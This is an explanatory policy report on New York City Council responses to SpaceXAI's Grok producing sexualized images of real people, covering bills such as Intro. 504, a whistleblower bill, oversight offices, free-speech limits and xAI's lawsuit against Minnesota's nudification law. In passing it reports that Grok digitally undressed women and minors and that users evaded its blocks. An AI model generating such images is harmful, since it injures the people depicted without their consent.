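None of the accounts of the hearing includes a reply from SpaceXAI to the verdict. Bot Mutiny noted that SpaceX had not answered CNBC's request for comment before the hearing either. The company's case is therefore limited to what Castillo Madrid reportedly told the committee.

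The company could also have argued that Menin judged too soon, although the reports do not show that it did. She rejected the testimony at the end of her remarks, before the safety team had any chance to examine the picture. On this view, a fairer process would have set a deadline for a written explanation and reserved judgment until then. But the company had received its first invitation a month earlier, and it did not need to investigate Menin's account to explain how it prevents sexualized images of real people.

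The company could also say that a government affairs manager is the wrong person to explain why a filter failed. Her uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that the safeguards were weak. But the company chose her to testify, so it can't reasonably blame the Council for what she couldn't explain.

A third defense could be that the witness was following legal advice about Kim's lawsuit. Lawyers routinely tell employees not to discuss a pending case, since a careless public statement can become evidence. This would explain the refusal to comment that EFE described, but not the ignorance that BKReader and Kang reported, because a witness who says she can't discuss a lawsuit admits she knows it exists.

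The lawsuit could also explain her ignorance, if the company's lawyers deliberately told her nothing. She could then testify truthfully that she did not know, and the companies would risk nothing in Kim's case. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be lawful. Menin would then be wrong about the witness but still have a good reason to be dissatisfied with SpaceXAI.

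## What the Council did next

De La Rosa promised letters, legislation and advocacy after the 16 October hearing. The Riverdale Press quoted her as saying the committee would continue "with letters prepared for follow-up", which suggests staff had already drafted some. Public records up to late November show no new action against SpaceXAI, and neither of the two bills the press linked to the hearing had come to a vote.

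### Letters, hearings and advocacy

News coverage doesn't mention a letter from the committee or a reply from SpaceXAI. The committee may have written privately, since a legislature doesn't publish all its correspondence. A letter would suit the questions Castillo Madrid left open, because the company could get the answers from the engineers who know them. The committee could ask, for example, what the safety team found out about Menin's picture, or how many employees now teach Grok what to refuse. But a letter wouldn't put anyone under oath, and the company could legally ignore it, in which case the Council would need another subpoena.

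The New York City Council issued no press releases about SpaceXAI in the weeks up to 12 November. The hearing calendar on intro.nyc, a website that tracks the Council's work, lists no hearings for the Committee on Technology between 16 November and 17 December. The only AI hearing listed in that period is on 11 December, held by the health and hospitals committees on AI in medicine and public health. Committees can add hearings at short notice.

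The reports mention no court action either. The Council had threatened to ask a judge to enforce its subpoena, but SpaceXAI eventually sent a witness, so there was little left to enforce. The Council could have argued that a witness who knew so little did not satisfy the subpoena, but that case would have been difficult because the subpoena let the company choose its representative.

Advocacy is the vaguest of the three promises. The Council advocates partly by passing resolutions that urge the state or Congress to act. The calendar includes resolutions on fair housing, fertility treatment and protection for Haitian migrants, but none on AI.

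The Council was willing to regulate companies' algorithms in other areas. On 12 November it approved Intro. 891, Menin's ban on personalized pricing.

### Intro. 504

Nantasha Williams introduced Intro. 504 on 29 January 2026, about two weeks after X restricted Grok's editing of real people's photos. The bill would work as an opt-out, although BKReader described it as a ban on unauthorized AI depictions of elected officials. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026), elected officials and candidates could notify the owner of an AI system in writing that they do not authorize manipulated audio, photos or videos with their likeness. Only owners that received this notice would have to adopt methods that stop users from making such material.

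An owner that broke the law would be guilty of a misdemeanor and could pay up to $2,500 per depiction. District attorneys normally prosecute misdemeanors in New York City. The official could also ask a court to prohibit the use of their image. The bill exempts media processed by a third party outside the owner's control. That would probably protect SpaceXAI if someone made a harmless picture with Grok and then altered it in another program.

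The Committee of the Whole has laid over Intro. 504, meaning it took up the bill and postponed a decision. The full Council sat as that committee on 5 October, so it probably considered the bill then.

A company might find the bill awkward to follow. A user can upload a photo of a Council member without typing her name, and a filter that looks for names would miss that request. The company would have to compare faces in uploaded photos with the faces of everyone who had sent a notice, which means scanning pictures uploaded by users who have nothing to do with city politics. A rule that protected everyone would be simpler to follow, because the software would only need to recognize that a photo shows a real person, without identifying who it is.

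A similar state bill has been in committee since 7 January 2026. BillTrack50's *NY A00235* (2025) summarizes it as requiring "reasonable methods" to prevent unauthorized realistic depictions of officials. The summary of Intro. 504 has no such qualifier. A company whose good filter occasionally failed would have a defense under the state's wording, but the city could perhaps fine it for every failure.

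### Menin's whistleblower bill

BKReader calls Menin's bill Introduction 2605, but that is unlikely to be its final number. Bill numbers for this session had reached only 1202 by 24 November, according to intro.nyc's *Recent Legislation Changes* (2026). The number 2605 fits the series of file numbers that the Council gives bills before formally introducing them. For example, *Annual reporting on algorithmic tools approved for use in schools* (2026) had the file number T2026-2129, and two committees held a hearing on it on 24 June, six days before the Council introduced it.

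No AI whistleblower bill appears among the Council's actions between 30 October and 24 November. The full Council could take up Menin's bill at its meetings scheduled for 3 and 17 December.

The bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties that authorities recover from AI companies that break the law. BKReader's one-sentence description doesn't specify the percentage, which laws would count, or which agency would pay.

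A state bill in LegiPlex, a database of legislation, offers people between 10 and 30 percent of the money from a successful case by the attorney general if their original information led to it. If Menin's bill used that range and Intro. 504 were already law, an engineer could be rewarded for reporting that her employer had switched off a filter. If prosecutors proved that the company's software then made 1,000 forbidden pictures of officials, the company would owe $2.5 million at the maximum fine of $2,500 each, and the engineer would receive between $250,000 and $750,000.

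For a single picture like Menin's, the reward would be between $250 and $750. Few engineers would risk their careers for that.

The reward also depends on the company having broken some other law. If no law requires a company to test its image tool, an employee who reveals that it skipped the tests gets no reward, because there is no fine to share. The bill would therefore do little about Grok's safeguards unless the Council or the state also set rules for them.

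A share of a fine also would not protect an employee from dismissal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect people who report security problems or legal violations involving AI, according to the summary on congress.wiki (2025). An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department did not act. The remedies include getting the job back and double back pay. The site records no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced.

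### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

At the October hearing, De La Rosa emphasized the need for oversight by the Office of Algorithmic Accountability, according to Calibre800. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Committee on Technology before De La Rosa, introduced the bill that creates the office, Intro. 199. The Council passed it unanimously in November 2025 as part of the GUARD Act, StateScoop reported in *New York City Council passes landmark AI oversight package*.

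According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office would analyze the algorithmic tools that city agencies themselves use, assess their risks before deployment, and take comments, questions and complaints from the public. The site's record ends with the bill awaiting the mayor's decision. Under the City Charter, a bill becomes law after 30 days if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it.

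Menin described the problem behind these bills at a 2024 hearing, citing a finding by the state comptroller's office that New York City had no effective framework for governing AI (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926*). She gave the example of a tool that schools used to plan each child's daily math lesson, which the education department had not reported to the city office responsible for algorithms. According to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025), the GUARD Act is at least the city's third attempt in six years to create such a framework.

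If a city agency wanted to use Grok, the office could assess it first. The Council would have to change the law to give the office authority over SpaceXAI's consumer product.

Intro. 919, which Council Member Julie Won introduced on 20 May 2026, would create a separate office of AI oversight within the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), the office's director would review complaints that someone had used AI in violation of the consumer protection laws the department enforces. Those laws bind businesses and might apply if a company misled customers about its safeguards, but they are poorly suited to a complaint from someone who appears in an altered photo and never bought or used the product. The bill is still in committee.

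### What the measures would have covered

| Measure | Menin's picture | The same picture of an ordinary resident | Kim's dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intro. 504 | Yes, if she had sent the company notice | No | No |
| Menin's whistleblower bill | Only if an insider's report led to a fine | Only if an insider's report led to a fine | No remedy described |
| Office of Algorithmic Accountability | No | No | No |
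| Intro. 919 | Perhaps, if the company had misled customers | Perhaps, if the company had misled customers | No |

The largest gap, in the middle column, is that Intro. 504 would give no rights to most of the people Grok digitally undressed in January, because they were not candidates for office. The bill would protect the Speaker from a picture that her constituents would still have to tolerate or fight under other laws. The harm that upset Menin at the hearing was to women and minors in general, though Council members also have good reason to worry about faked videos of politicians.

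The Council could not help Kim in any event. He is suing in California under that state's law, and a city bill could not change the rules for a 2025 dismissal there.

### Free speech

Intro. 504 also has a constitutional problem. The First Amendment strongly protects mockery of public officials, and the bill's summary does not limit it to sexual or deceptive pictures. A mayor could send notices to every AI company and prevent New Yorkers from using their software to make an obvious parody of him. A court would probably ask why the Council had not chosen a narrower restriction.

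Courts have split over laws on political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Fortune (2026) reported in July that a court had blocked California's election deepfake law on free speech grounds, while Minnesota's law had so far survived a challenge. X sued over the Minnesota law in April 2025, arguing that it was too vague, violated free speech and conflicted with federal protections for online services, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025).

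A ban on nonconsensual sexualized images of real people would be easier to defend because it leaves most political satire alone. But Minnesota passed a roughly similar law in 2026, and Musk's AI company sued over that too.

### xAI's suit against Minnesota

Minnesota's legislature passed the law by 132 votes to 1 in the House and 65 to 0 in the Senate, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. It bars websites, apps and other services from letting users generate realistic images of a real person's intimate parts that the original photo does not show. The definition of these parts, given in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), a release from the state attorney general's office, covers the buttocks, breasts and inner thighs as well as the genitals and groin. The company that provides the tool, rather than the user, pays the penalty.

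MPR News (2026) reported a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, 200 times the maximum fine in Intro. 504. Victims can also sue for damages. The law protects ordinary residents too, and it does not require anyone to notify the company first.

xAI, as the company still called itself in the case, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It did not contest the state's interest in stopping people from spreading such images, the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026) reported. Its argument was that the law also banned a great deal of lawful speech. The definition of an intimate part includes the breast, so xAI argued that it could cover a picture of shirtless men. One example in the complaint, which News From The States quotes, is an image of the President and Vice President with bare chests.

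The company also objected to the size of the penalties. It calculated that a service could owe $50 billion if users made 100,000 forbidden images. According to The Next Web (2026), the company told the court that it would have to cut back Grok Imagine's editing features to comply. The Next Web called xAI's broad reading of the law contestable. The law exempts tools that require real technical skill from the user.

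xAI also argued in its appeal that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported this on 2 October, two weeks before Menin confronted the company's witness about her own picture. The company's two arguments can be consistent, because a filter that stops sexual pictures might properly allow a shirtless politician. But a company with effective protections should have little to fear from penalties for sexual images, so its $50 billion example is persuasive only if the law really does cover many innocent pictures.

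The company had also begun suing users who it alleges evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent. Minnesota's law puts the responsibility on the company instead.

Minnesota replied that the free speech claims would fail and that xAI had waited too long to bring them. It also moved to dismiss the case, arguing in part that xAI had no standing to sue. On 31 July and again on 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the attorney general's office, quotes him as writing that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, and that the public interest favored the state "steeply". He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a lawyer's record of the case.

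xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while the appeal continues. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). News coverage shows no later ruling.

New York is in a different federal circuit, so the order does not bind judges there. The order also gives no reasons, which leaves the Council with little guidance on how to draft a law that would survive. The Council could still avoid some of xAI's objections by defining sexualized images more carefully and setting a smaller penalty. Even at $2,500 per image, 100,000 images would cost a company $250 million.

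### Federal and state law

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. In MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that under this law states can regulate the people who make and spread deepfakes, but only the federal government can regulate the platforms. On that view, the Council could not fine X for a fake picture that a user made elsewhere and posted on the platform.

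SpaceXAI has a weaker argument that someone else provided the content when Grok makes the picture, because the user supplies a photo and a request but the company's software generates the body. Minnesota's law leaves Section 230 intact, and AI Challenge Watch lists only free speech claims in xAI's lawsuit. Intro. 504 is aimed at owners of AI systems, which makes it less vulnerable to Section 230 than a rule for social networks would be.

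New York State law will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to write and follow a safety plan from 1 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. In New York, a state law can displace local rules even without a direct conflict, if the legislature meant to take over the whole subject. A Council bill that required safety plans for the same models could be displaced this way, though a bill on sexualized images would be less likely to be.

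Federal politicians have tried to stop local AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state and local AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a city law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law was invalid. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt child safety protections. That law would therefore be less likely to override a Council bill on sexualized images of children than a general AI bill.
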